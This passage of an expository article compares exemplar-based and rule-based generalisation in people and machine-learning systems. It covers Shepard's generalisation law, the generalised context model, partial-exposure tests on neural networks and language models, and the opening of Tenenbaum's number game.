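# Generalising from nearby examples versus learning abstract rules

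## Two ways to go beyond the examples

Generalising means using past cases to decide a new one. Psychologists have argued for decades about how people do it, and researchers now ask the same question about machine-learning systems. On one account, a learner compares the new case with stored cases and relies on the most similar. On the other, it applies an abstract rule it has inferred from past cases.

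The two ways can give very different answers. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) uses a 1998 experiment by Shanks and Darby as an example. Participants saw "foods" labelled with letters, some singly and some in pairs, and judged whether each meal would cause an allergic reaction. In a simplified set of similar cases, foods A and B each cause a reaction when eaten alone, but not when eaten together. C and D are each safe alone, but cause a reaction together. E and F each cause a reaction alone. Would eating E and F together cause a reaction?

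One learner reasons that each food causes a reaction, so the meal will too. Another has noticed that two foods together always have the opposite effect to each one alone, and expects no reaction. Some of Shanks and Darby's participants answered the first way and others the second.

Both learners fit all eight observations perfectly, so the observations can't decide between them. Serving E and F together would settle that one meal but leave the next untried pair just as uncertain. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) state in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that data always underdetermine decisions about unseen cases. A learner decides these cases using its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one way of extending the data over others that fit equally well.

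An exemplar is an example that a learner has seen and stored, either as an explicit memory or in the weights of a neural network. In exemplar-based generalisation, the learner judges a new case by its similarity to stored exemplars across many or all of its features. In rule-based generalisation, the learner uses only the few features included in a compact rule. The second diner considers only whether the foods come together and what they did alone, regardless of which foods they are.

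The two strategies often give the same answer between observed cases and different answers beyond them. Suppose a learner has seen 2 paired with 4, 4 with 8 and 6 with 12. For 5, averaging the answers for the two nearest cases gives 10, and so does doubling. Predicting between observed cases like this is called interpolation. For 20, doubling gives 40, while copying the answer for the nearest case gives 12. Predicting outside the observed range is called extrapolation, a term that also covers predictions for new combinations of familiar features.

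### How generalisation falls off with distance

"Similar" needs a measure before anyone can test a theory built on it. The psychologist Roger Shepard supplied one. Researchers collect similarity ratings, or counts of how often people confuse two stimuli, for every pair in a set. An algorithm called multidimensional scaling then places the stimuli as points in a "psychological space", with similar ones close together. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance *d* between them:

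$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$$

where *k* is a positive constant that sets how fast the curve drops. If one unit of distance halves the probability, two units quarter it.

Shepard did not only fit this curve to data. He derived it from a guess that any learner has to make. A young bird has eaten one worm and found it good. Good worms occupy some region of the space of worm colours, and this worm lies inside it, but the bird knows neither where the region sits nor how wide it is. Take a single dimension, and let the region be an interval of length *s* that is equally likely to lie anywhere around the known worm. The chance that it also covers a second worm at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s* when *s* is greater than *d*, and zero otherwise. Averaging over all lengths, with weight *p*(*s*) on each, gives

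$$g(d) = \int_d^{\infty} p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) ds$$

The second derivative of this function is *p*(*d*)/*d*, which is never negative. So the curve starts steep and flattens out, whatever the bird believes about the widths of regions. For one natural choice, *p*(*s*) = *s*e^(−*s*/μ)/μ², where μ sets the scale, the integral equals exactly e^(−*d*/μ).

The law covers generalisation from a single example. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that the curve should move towards the true probabilities as the learner finds out which other stimuli have the consequence.

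Most of the early evidence for Shepard's universal law came from small sets of simple stimuli. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (Cheng, 2000) found exponential curves in bees searching for food at varying distances and directions from a landmark. The largest test, *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023), used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. The researchers told participants that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and asked how likely the animal in another was to have it too. They collected 390,819 such judgments from 2,406 people and added 214,200 similarity ratings from an earlier study. An exponential curve correlated with the data at .96 on average, after correction for noise in the ratings.

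That figure flatters the law somewhat. Multidimensional scaling already assumes that similarity drops with distance, so the judgments could only test the shape of the drop. On the enzyme question the shape made little difference: the exponential explained 52, 32 and 20 per cent of the raw variance for animals, fruits and vegetables, and a straight line explained 50, 30 and 18. The plain similarity ratings favoured the exponential much more clearly. (Marjieh and colleagues call the curve "concave", but the positive second derivatives they report belong to a convex one.)

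One known exception is that a bell-shaped Gaussian curve can fit better when stimuli are so alike that people mix them up. Nosofsky (1988) recounts that Shepard suspected the Gaussian reflected noise in perception and memory. In Shepard's sense, a learner generalises only when they can tell two things apart and treat them alike anyway.

### The generalised context model

Shepard's law covers one stored case and one new one. A working theory of categories has to combine many stored cases, and Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed the simplest way of doing that. The new item calls up the stored items that resemble it, and the judgment comes from those alone, with no summary of the category anywhere. Robert Nosofsky joined this idea to Shepard's psychological space in the generalised context model, which has been the standard exemplar model since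 the 1980s. The probability that a learner puts item *i* into category *J* is

$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in J} s_{ij}\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{K}\left(\sum_{k \in K} s_{ik}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

with

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \left(\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im} - x_{jm}|^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The numerator adds up the similarity *s* between the new item and every stored exemplar *j* of category *J*. The denominator does the same for each category *K*, with *k* running over its exemplars, and adds the results. When the exponent γ is 1, the learner chooses categories in proportion to their summed similarity. At higher values, it increasingly favours the category with the highest sum. Similarity is Shepard's exponential function of the distance *d*, and the sensitivity *c* sets how quickly it falls as *d* grows.

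In the formula for distance, *x* with the subscripts *i* and *m* is the value of item *i* on dimension *m*, and *w* is the attention the learner pays to that dimension. The exponent *r* determines how differences on separate dimensions combine. With *r* = 1, the differences add up, which suits features that people can easily consider separately, such as shape and colour. With *r* = 2, distance is measured in a straight line, which suits features that people perceive as a whole.

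Applying the model to the meals expresses the first diner's reasoning in numbers. Each food is a dimension, with the value 1 if it is on the plate and 0 if not; *r*, γ and every weight equal 1, and *c* equals 2. The meal of E and F lies at distance 1 from E alone and from F alone, at distance 3 from the other single foods, and at distance 4 from the two stored pairs. Its summed similarity is 0.276 to the meals that caused a reaction and 0.005 to those that did not, so the model predicts a reaction with probability 0.98. With the same settings, it gives the correct outcome for each of the eight stored meals a probability between 0.78 and 0.96.

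### Memorising, comparing and following a rule

Memorisation means reproducing observed cases, and by itself it implies nothing about new ones. A table of the eight meals has no entry for E with F. The generalised context model also stores all eight, but it gives an answer for any meal. So finding that a learner has kept its examples does not show that it failed to generalise. Taylor and colleagues also point out that people often generalise even when answering about items they have studied heavily, so a correct answer to an old item need not come from memory.

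Comparing and rule-following are harder to separate, because comparing can gradually come to resemble following a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues describe objects with nonce names (invented words). Suppose a green diamond is a "dax" and a purple circle is a "fep". A green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the fep, so a generalised context model that attends equally to colour and shape gives each name a probability of one half. With *c* still at 2 and three quarters of the attention on colour, the probability of "dax" rises to 0.73. With all the attention on colour, it reaches 0.88, or near certainty if *c* is larger. The model then sorts objects as the rule "green things are daxes" would, although it still uses only stored examples.

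Pothos (2005), in *The rules versus similarity distinction*, argues that a rule is a similarity comparison involving only one or a few properties, and that overall similarity is the other end of the same scale. Smith (2005), in *Rule and similarity as prototype concepts*, agrees that there is a continuum but sets stricter criteria for a typical rule: it is explicitly represented, its user can state it in words, and applying it takes selective attention to a few features.

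Others think the scale hides a difference in kind. Bailey (2005) argues in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations* that a rule operates mainly on the new item, while similarity is a relation between that item and another of the same type. Destrebecqz (2005) accepts the continuum but distinguishes "rule-like" behaviour from "rule-based" knowledge, which must be conscious when a person applies it. That criterion may work for people, but it is not much use for studying pigeons or neural networks.

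Taylor and colleagues also cite an experiment as evidence against a single process. Casale and colleagues taught people to sort stimuli on either side of a boundary, then tested them on stimuli from an untrained region that the same boundary divided. People carried their learning over only when they could easily put the boundary into words. The continuum view can at least partly explain this result. If one dimension determines the category and the learner ignores the other, a stimulus that is new only on the ignored dimension is still close to the old ones.

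The allergy rule is a tougher case, I think, than any single-feature rule, because no weighting of the individual foods produces it.

Pothos's scale can account for this only if it admits abstract features, such as "comes as a pair" and "the parts cause a reaction alone". The meal of E and F then matches the meal of A and B, so similarity also gives "no reaction". But Pothos concedes that once abstract properties count, similarity becomes arbitrarily flexible unless some principle limits which ones are relevant. Calling a learner exemplar-based therefore means little until someone has specified which features count.

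### Two senses of "conservative"

Conservative generalisation extends what was learned only to cases near the observed ones, and "near" can mean two things. One is similarity of features. Taylor and colleagues give the example of someone bitten by a stranger's German Shepherd, whose fear fades as dogs look less like the one that bit them. This person grows anxious around other German Shepherds and other large dogs but stays relaxed with the neighbour's chihuahua.

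A different victim might conclude that German Shepherds bite and that other dogs do not. This conclusion is conservative because it covers a narrow set of cases, but it includes a small, floppy-eared German Shepherd puppy, which looks little like the biter, and excludes a large husky, which looks more like it. Evidence that people favour the narrower of two sets that both fit their examples (the size principle, in the psychology of concepts) therefore does not show that they generalise only to cases with similar features.

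### Why orderly behaviour settles little

Rule-users and exemplar-users both classify ordinary test items correctly and consistently, so success on these items doesn't show that a learner has a rule. Suppose the training set holds a green diamond called "dax" and a purple diamond called "fep", and the test item is a green circle. A rule-user goes by colour and answers "dax". An exemplar-user also answers "dax", because the circle matches neither diamond in shape but matches the dax in colour. Dasgupta and colleagues separate the two only by adding another object to the training set, in what they call the partial-exposure condition.

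People often classify the most typical member of a category at least as well as the examples they trained on, even when they have never seen it. The generalised context model predicts this because a typical item is close to many stored examples from its own category and few from any other. Researchers had taken the result as a sign that people abstract a summary of the category, but it can be explained without one.

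In another experiment, Ashby and colleagues had five people sort stimuli into two categories whose best dividing line had a slope of 0.60. All five sorted as if the line were flatter. The researchers interpreted this as the influence of a verbal rule based on orientation alone, which would produce a horizontal line. But orientation was also the more informative dimension. If learners attend more to orientation, distances in the exemplar model stretch along that dimension, which also flattens the model's dividing line.

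To tell the two apart after learning, researchers need a test on which they predict different answers, or another kind of evidence. Researchers can hold certain pairings of familiar features out of training, then test whether the learner responds to them as the nearby examples or the rule would predict. They can also fit an exemplar model and a rule model to the same responses and compare how well each predicts individual cases. If the learner is a machine, they can inspect its internals for the stored examples or the computation that produced the answer.

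## Sorting objects by shape and colour

The simplest held-out test uses two features and holds out one combination of them. Dasgupta and colleagues modelled theirs on experiments in cognitive psychology, and it works on any system that sorts things into classes, without access to the system's internals. One feature, the discriminant, decides the label, and the other, the distractor, has no effect on it. The researchers train the same kind of learner from scratch on three different training sets and give it the same test object each time.

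In this example, colour is the discriminant and shape is the distractor, so green objects are daxes and purple objects are feps. The test object is a green circle, which does not appear in any of the three training sets.

### Three training sets

In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees green diamonds named "dax" and purple circles named "fep". Colour and shape predict the name equally well, so a green circle could have either name, and the learner's answer shows which feature it picks up more readily. Dasgupta and colleagues define the feature-level bias as the share of answers that follow the discriminant, minus one half.

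In the zero-shot condition, all the training objects are diamonds. The green ones are named "dax" and the purple ones "fep". Because shape never varies, the learner has no reason to connect it with either name.

Partial exposure adds purple circles, also named "fep". Green diamonds make up half of the training set and the two purple kinds a quarter each, so the names stay equally common. The new objects obey the colour rule, so a learner that already has the rule doesn't need to change it. A learner that compares whole objects has now seen a fep with the same shape as the test object.

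The second measure is the exemplar-versus-rule propensity: accuracy on the green circle after zero-shot training, minus accuracy after partial exposure. A learner that goes by colour alone scores the same both times, so its gap is 0. (So does a learner that guesses. A small gap is evidence of a rule only when zero-shot accuracy is high.)

### The gap in numbers

The generalised context model favours the category whose stored examples have the greatest total similarity to the new object. If each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by 0.2, the green circle has a similarity of 0.2 to the green diamond, which differs in one feature, and 0.04 to the purple diamond, which differs in two. After zero-shot training, the model therefore gives "dax", the green diamond's label, a probability of 0.2/0.24, or 0.83.

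For partial exposure, we count two green diamonds for every one purple diamond and one purple circle. The daxes contribute 0.4 and the feps 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, so the probability of "dax" drops to 0.4/0.64, or about 0.63.

| Condition | Training objects | Exemplar learner answers "dax" | Colour-rule learner answers "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds ½, purple circles ½ | 0.50 | depends on the feature it picked |
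| Zero-shot | green diamonds ½, purple diamonds ½ | 0.83 | 1 |
| Partial exposure | green diamonds ½, purple diamonds ¼, purple circles ¼ | 0.63 | 1 |

The exemplar learner's gap is 0.21. Without the extra green diamonds its partial-exposure figure would be 0.45, and part of the gap would come merely from "fep" being the commoner name. For any mismatch factor *s*, with equal attention to both features, the gap is

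$$\frac{1}{1+s} - \frac{2}{3+s} = \frac{1-s}{(1+s)(3+s)}$$

which can approach one third, when *s* is tiny, but never exceed it.

The gap depends on that equal attention. If an exemplar model attends only to colour, it sorts objects as the colour rule would, so its gap is 0. *Focused and distributed*, a study of category learning in pigeons, measured attention by fitting the generalised context model to each bird and scoring how widely the bird spread its attention, from 0 for a single feature to 1 for all features equally. The partial-exposure test would class a learner as a rule user if its attention score was 0 and its one feature was the discriminant. The gap therefore measures how much an unnecessary feature affects the decision, and is weak evidence of whether the learner keeps its examples.

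### Testing the measure on models that people understand

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measure on models whose behaviour they could set by hand, before moving to networks. The data were 75 points in a plane, with the horizontal position as the discriminant and the vertical position as the distractor.

One model was a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs. It had an extra input, the product of the two features, which let it treat particular combinations specially. With no constraint on its weights, the model showed a clear gap. Penalising the squares of the weights, which shrinks them all, reduced the gap. Penalising their absolute sizes, which tends to push unneeded weights to exactly zero, removed it.

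The other was a Gaussian process, which predicts each new point from the training points around it. Its lengthscale sets how far a training point's influence extends. Short lengthscales, which make every prediction depend on close neighbours, gave the largest gaps. The measure therefore changes in the expected direction at both extremes.

Small neural networks fell in between, and widening a network's single hidden layer increased the gap. A deep network with the same number of units as the wide one had about the same gap, although deeper networks can express more functions. Capacity seems to be necessary for generalising from exemplars, but not the only cause.

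### Is it only a correlation?

Spurious correlation is a more ordinary explanation for a drop under partial exposure. Every circle in this training is a fep, so shape and name correlate at 0.58, and networks are well known to rely on such correlations. The correlation is absent in zero-shot training.

Dasgupta and colleagues answered by building other training sets with the same correlation of 0.58. Networks trained on these did much better on the test combination, nearly as well as after zero-shot training. Equal correlations produced different behaviour, so the correlation alone can't explain the results.

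The control has a weakness. If the version for face images were translated into daxes and feps, 82.5 per cent of the purple objects and 25 per cent of the green ones would be circles. One training object in eight would then be a green circle, the combination that the test is supposed to hold out. The exemplar learner above also improves with that mix, from 0.63 to 0.70.

No better control of this kind exists. If the two names are equally common and there are no green circles, the correlation depends only on the share of circles among the purple objects. It is 0.58 only when that share is one half, which is the partial-exposure condition itself. The comparison still rules out correlation as the full explanation, but it doesn't establish that similarity to stored examples explains the rest.

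### Film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues ran a test on real text with about 21,000 film reviews and a small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word. The discriminant was whether the review was positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which appears in roughly half of the reviews and no more often in positive reviews than in negative ones.

After zero-shot training on reviews without the word "film", the network classified held-out reviews containing it with 84 per cent accuracy. Under partial exposure, the network also saw "film" reviews from one side only. Its accuracy on "film" reviews from the other side fell to 30.1 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The gap of 0.54 is larger than any learner with equal attention could produce.

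The cue-conflict condition explains the excess. There the network followed sentiment only 19.7 per cent of the time, a feature-level bias of −0.3, because a single word is much easier to pick up than the tone of a whole review. Let a mismatch in sentiment multiply similarity by *a* and a mismatch in the word by *b*. The exemplar model then gives

$$P_{\text{conflict}} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad P_{\text{zero-shot}} = \frac{1}{1+a}, \qquad P_{\text{partial}} = \frac{2b}{2b+a+ab}$$

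Setting *a* to 0.19 and *b* to 0.047 reproduces the first two results and gives 0.32 for the third, close to the observed 0.30. An exemplar learner that weights one word too heavily would behave much as this network did. Without that preference, but with the same zero-shot accuracy, the network's gap would have been only 0.21 instead of 0.54. Much of the gap therefore reflects which feature was easy, so raw gaps shouldn't be used to rank systems by how exemplar-based they are.

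The experiments on faces address this with six pairs of attributes, such as "male" and "high cheekbones", that differ in how easy they are to learn. The learners were residual networks, a standard design for images, of many widths and depths. No pair gave a significantly negative gap. The gap varied with the feature-level bias, but a line fitted through the pairs still predicted a positive gap where that bias was zero. Network size made no difference, unlike in the small networks above.

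Removing training data can therefore improve accuracy. Blond men are rare in this collection of celebrity photographs, so the collection naturally resembles partial exposure. A small residual network trained to recognise men was 60.2 per cent accurate on blond men when its training set included photographs labelled blond and not male, and 75.1 per cent accurate without those photographs. When the task was to recognise blond hair, removing the men with other hair colours raised accuracy on blond men from 49.8 to 68.2 per cent.

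The exemplar model predicts such gains, but a learner that only tracks correlations would benefit too, because discarding those photographs removes the correlation between blond hair and not being male.

### Do people follow the rule here?

Dasgupta and colleagues contrast their networks with people, assuming that people typically follow the rule when they see the missing combination. They did not test people themselves but relied on older experiments with different designs, and the most closely related human evidence is mixed.

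*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) reviews several experiments in which everyone learned the training items but people responded differently to new ones. In a study by McDaniel and colleagues, participants learned to predict one number from another. The true relation was V-shaped, but training covered only a narrow range around the bottom of the V. Everyone could interpolate within that range. Outside it, some continued the arms of the V upwards, while others kept giving values no higher than those they had seen. Little and McDaniel found a similar split with pairs of shapes. Some people sorted new pairs by the relation between the two shapes and others by overall resemblance, and participants' descriptions of their strategies matched their answers.

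Herzog and Goldwater then gave people five learning tasks and three tests of working memory. People's tendency to rely on rules or on examples carried over from task to task and was unrelated to their working memory. "People typically follow the rule" is therefore an awkward generalisation, because some people fairly consistently rely on examples instead.

The same person can also shift between following a rule and generalising by similarity. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, taught people to distinguish two stimuli on a continuum and then tested them on a wider range. People who could use a relational rule throughout the test gave steadily stronger responses the further a stimulus lay in the correct direction. In a group whose rule worked on only half of the test trials, responses peaked a little beyond the trained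 stimulus and then fell away, as they do when animals generalise by physical similarity.

Age may also matter. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* describes an experiment in which Deng and Sloutsky asked four-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults to classify two species of alien. One feature identified the species perfectly, and the others were moderately reliable. The paper cites this line of work to support the view that children focus more on the most informative cue as they get older.

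Many adults would probably call the green circle a dax. But showing that people in general do so, and that networks therefore differ from a human norm, requires an experiment that gives people the same three training sets.

### The same test in the weights and in the prompt

The early networks learned only by changing their weights during training. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also learn from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning.

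The researchers first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial stimuli. Each stimulus was a string of 64 numbers, with half encoding each feature so that neither was favoured. The model received 12 labelled stimuli and then a query. To test learning in the weights, the researchers trained it on partial-exposure data with fixed labels and made the 12 preceding examples uninformative. The trained transformers always labelled the missing combination according to the rule.

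Before they could be tested on learning from the prompt, the transformers had to be pretrained to use one. In pretraining, the labels changed with every sequence, and the query always belonged to one of three classes just shown. The transformers could solve these problems either by finding the matching example or by working out a rule, so this stage shouldn't have favoured either approach. They were then given prompts containing three of the four combinations. They chose the label of the example that shared one feature with the query as often as the label of the example that shared the other. They weren't picking at random, because they chose a third label in the prompt less often.

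That even split is odd because Chan and colleagues showed the example on the rule's side twice as often, to balance the labels. A model that adds up similarity over every copy should therefore lean towards the rule, at about 0.63. Leaving out the repetition gave the same pattern of results. The transformers apparently compared the query with each kind of example and gave little weight to the number of copies.

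Chan and colleagues next tested a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), pretrained on text from the web. They might tell it that red triangles and red squares are "hib" and blue squares are "fep", then ask about a blue triangle, which is "fep" under the colour rule. Since a language model may be biased towards colour words, they compared each result with a cue-conflict prompt, where the model did favour colour. Under partial exposure, its answers shifted towards whichever feature was predictive, colour or shape. The researchers interpreted this as partly rule-based generalisation.

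A pure exemplar learner wouldn't produce that rise. With these unbalanced prompts, the generalised context model above would produce a slight fall, from 0.50 to 0.45. But an exemplar learner that shifted its attention to the predictive feature on reading the prompt would produce the rise, so the test can't distinguish such a learner from a rule user.

Models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters moved less, and the smallest hardly at all. Adding layers, attention heads or classes to the transformers trained from scratch had no comparable effect. But when the researchers pretrained a transformer on sequences in which only the rule gave the correct label, it applied rules to held-out sequences too. They suggest that natural language contains enough rule-like structure to have the same effect, and that only larger models pick it up.

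### Squaring the two sets of results

The networks of Dasgupta and colleagues tended to generalise from examples, while the small transformers followed the rule completely, even though both learned in their weights. A theory of how networks handle new combinations offers a way to reconcile these results.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models, which keep a fixed internal representation of the inputs. Training changes only how the output is computed from it. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights behave in much the same way. They prove that when an input has two features, a kernel model's output for an unseen combination is the sum of a value for the first feature and a value for the second. The model can also learn a value for each whole combination it sees in training, but these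 values don't help with unseen combinations.

Here "dax" is scored as +1 and "fep" as −1. Under partial exposure, a model that only adds separate values for colour and shape must give the green circle the green diamond's score plus the purple circle's, minus the purple diamond's. This is 1 + (−1) − (−1) = +1, which is the rule's answer. If the model also stores part of each label for a whole combination, such as "green diamond" or "purple circle", that part doesn't contribute to the green circle's score. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

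A small calculation shows how it produces the gap. Suppose the fixed representation gives two objects a similarity of 0.3 when they share one feature and 0 when they share none, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the labels. The green circle then scores +0.43 after zero-shot training but only +0.22 after partial exposure, whereas a learner that used only the rule would score +1 in both conditions. If the similarity for one shared feature is 0.5 instead, the gap disappears and the model also scores +1 in both conditions.

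Networks that start from small weights or have few units tend to change their representations during training. Such a network could stop encoding shape, which would close the leak. Perhaps the small transformers did this and the earlier networks largely didn't. The larger gaps in wide single-layer networks fit this idea, but the residual networks don't obviously fit it, since their gaps didn't depend on width. Settling this would require measuring how much the representations changed in each case.

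The stimuli could also explain some of the difference. A score of +0.22 still favours "dax", so a network that always outputs the label its score favours would be right every time on clean artificial inputs. Photographs and film reviews vary in many other ways, so a score this weak would often lead to errors.

### What makes training data favour rules

Chan and colleagues could induce rule use by training on tasks that required it, but left open which property of ordinary data would do so. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied this question with a task whose rule concerns only the positions of symbols. The model sees three symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new ones, and must complete the new triple in the same pattern. For instance, after "cat dog dog", "sun hat" should continue with "hat".

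A network could answer correctly by using the pattern or by relying on learned associations with particular symbols. To distinguish these, Li and Webb took the network's average internal activity at the third symbol for ABA prompts and for ABB prompts, then swapped one average for the other without changing the prompt. If the network represents the pattern separately from the symbols, its answer should change to the one the other pattern requires. They call the share of prompts where this happens the flip rate.

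More varied data sharply raised the flip rate. When accuracy reached 95 per cent, the flip rate was 0 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 symbols, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. With 100 symbols, training on ten patterns instead of two raised it from 5 to 95 per cent. Increasing the number of training examples from 200 to 100,000 raised it from about 0 to 100 per cent, but the networks with few examples had failed to generalise at all, so their low scores are less informative.

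Li and Webb also ran an experiment that offers the closest parallel to shape in the dax test. During training, they restricted some symbols to role A and others to role B, so that a symbol's identity became a shortcut to its role. The networks did nearly perfectly on ordinary test prompts however many symbols were restricted. But as the restriction went from none of the vocabulary to all of it, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost 0, and with 100 symbols the fully restricted networks failed when the symbols switched roles. With a much larger vocabulary they coped with the switch, even though the shortcut was just as available, because the pattern is easier to learn than ten thousand separate associations, while a hundred are easy to learn one by one.

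Flip rates did not depend much on architecture. They stayed at about 90 per cent or higher when Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols. Even a plain multilayer network with no attention mechanism reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps to solve the task.

This helps explain why Chan and colleagues did not get more rule use from the prompt when they added classes to their artificial data. In their pretraining, a network could always succeed by finding the matching example, however many classes there were, whereas Li and Webb's task has no matching example. Variety seems to push a network towards a rule when it makes the alternatives harder, and otherwise may have very little effect.

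Li and Webb's networks were small and reproduced only part of the mechanism that researchers have found in large language models. They developed the components that infer the pattern, but applied the pattern in a different way.

Size also had the opposite effect here. On 50 symbols, a tiny network with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96 per cent by the time it solved the task. The standard network, with 86 million parameters, had a flip rate of 0 at the same stage and did not acquire the symbolic solution until about 6.5 times later in training. Li and Webb think the tiny network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

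### Copying or combining in full-sized models

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 pretrained language models on a task close to partial exposure. A prompt assigns made-up endings to four meanings, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows invented words with three of the four combinations of size and number, and the model has to produce the fourth, in this case the word for many big wugs. Combining the endings for big and many gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the example of one big thing gives "wug-or-um".

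The rule here is to combine both features, whereas the colour rule in the dax test was to ignore one. In both tests, the nearest example and the rule lead to different answers.

Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the combined one, and three were undecided. These groups didn't divide by size. Pythia-12B preferred the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, with roughly a seventh of its parameters, preferred the combined one. Chan and colleagues found that rule use increased with size across three models, but evidently a model's training can matter more than its size.

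Yang and colleagues also tested checkpoints, copies of models saved during pretraining. At each checkpoint, they blocked the model's access either to the nearest example's ending or to the word in the question that called for a different ending, and compared the effects. In OLMo-2-7B, the nearest example had more influence at first, and the question word overtook it somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens (word pieces) of training text. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to produce the missing form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. Eleven of the sixteen series of checkpoints never exceeded the accuracy threshold.

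Copying apparently does not hide an ability the model already has. When Yang and colleagues penalised the parts of a small model that promoted the copied answer, those parts stopped attending to the nearest ending, but the model still never produced the correct form. Further training helped when the documents defined endings and then required their use, but not when they merely contained definitions.

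### Switching back and forth during pretraining

Models don't always improve as steadily as OLMo-2-7B did. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked two families of models using prompts in which a shallow pattern and the actual task lead to different answers. In one set, the answers to a series of additions and subtractions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the last question, whose answer breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B answered 81 per cent of these correctly after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

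Another set reversed familiar labels, so favourable film reviews were labelled negative in the prompt's examples and unfavourable ones positive. Models switched repeatedly between the labels they had learned in pretraining and the ones in the prompt. Larger models followed the prompt more often, and on one collection of reviews the small ones never really did.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations for what they call mode-hopping. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable over the same checkpoints. The jumps also appeared in the answer probabilities, so pass-or-fail scoring wasn't causing them. A single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them.

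They suggest that shallow and general solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails. To test this, they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen because it had earlier pushed the model towards either pattern-matching or the real task. The model's behaviour settled in the intended direction, but the trial was small and used only the prompts whose answers run 1, 2, 3.

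These switches don't fit neatly into the distinction between generalising from examples and learning rules. A model that makes each answer one more than the last is following a compact rule, but it is the wrong rule and ignores nearly everything in the question. The reversed labels likewise set an old mapping against a new one. Models also switched on the set in which every example has the same answer, which is the closest in the collection to plain copying.

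The speed of these changes matters for all the comparisons between models, however, because a partial-exposure score from a single checkpoint might be quite different a few days of training earlier or later. OLMo3-32B collapsed and recovered over 40 billion tokens, while the interval in which Yang and colleagues located OLMo-2-7B's change of control spans nearly 300 billion. Some of their other series reversed for a while or changed direction repeatedly.

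## Guessing a number concept from a few examples

The daxes and feps differ in only two features, which leaves a learner few rules to choose from. Numbers have many more properties. For example, 16 is even, a square, a power of two and close to 17. Someone who knows only that 16 fits a hidden concept must guess which of these properties matters. In the number game, a psychological experiment based on this problem, a player sees one or a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a concept and judges which other numbers fit it too.

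In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum showed eight people either one or four examples of a number concept, then asked them to rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to it. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but slightly higher ones to numbers that were close to 16 or arithmetically similar to it. For example, they rated 8 higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87.

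After people saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, almost all their ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they distinguished multiples of ten from other numbers in the same way. Neither conclusion followed logically from the examples, since all the numbers in both sets are also even.

When the four examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple arithmetical rule, the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the lowest and highest. The same eight people therefore looked like they were switching between exemplar learning and rule learning from trial to trial.

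### The size principle

Tenenbaum explains both patterns with one calculation. In his model, the learner starts with 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers that the concept might cover. Of these, 5,050 are intervals of consecutive numbers, such as 20 to 30, and 33 are arithmetical sets, such as primes, squares and multiples of three. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is how plausible it is before the learner sees any examples. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of seeing the examples if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

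If the examples are random draws from the concept, the likelihood of *n* examples *X* under a hypothesis *h* is

$$p(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^{n} & \text{if every example is in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where |*h*| is how many numbers the hypothesis covers. This is the size principle: of two hypotheses that both fit, the smaller one has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

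There are fifty even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, from 2 to 64. The chance of drawing 16 is 1/50 from the first set and 1/6 from the second, so one example favours powers of two by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. After four examples the factor is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. None of the examples contradicts "even numbers", but four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

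To judge a new number *y*, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it:

$$p(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h\,:\,y \in h} p(h \mid X)$$

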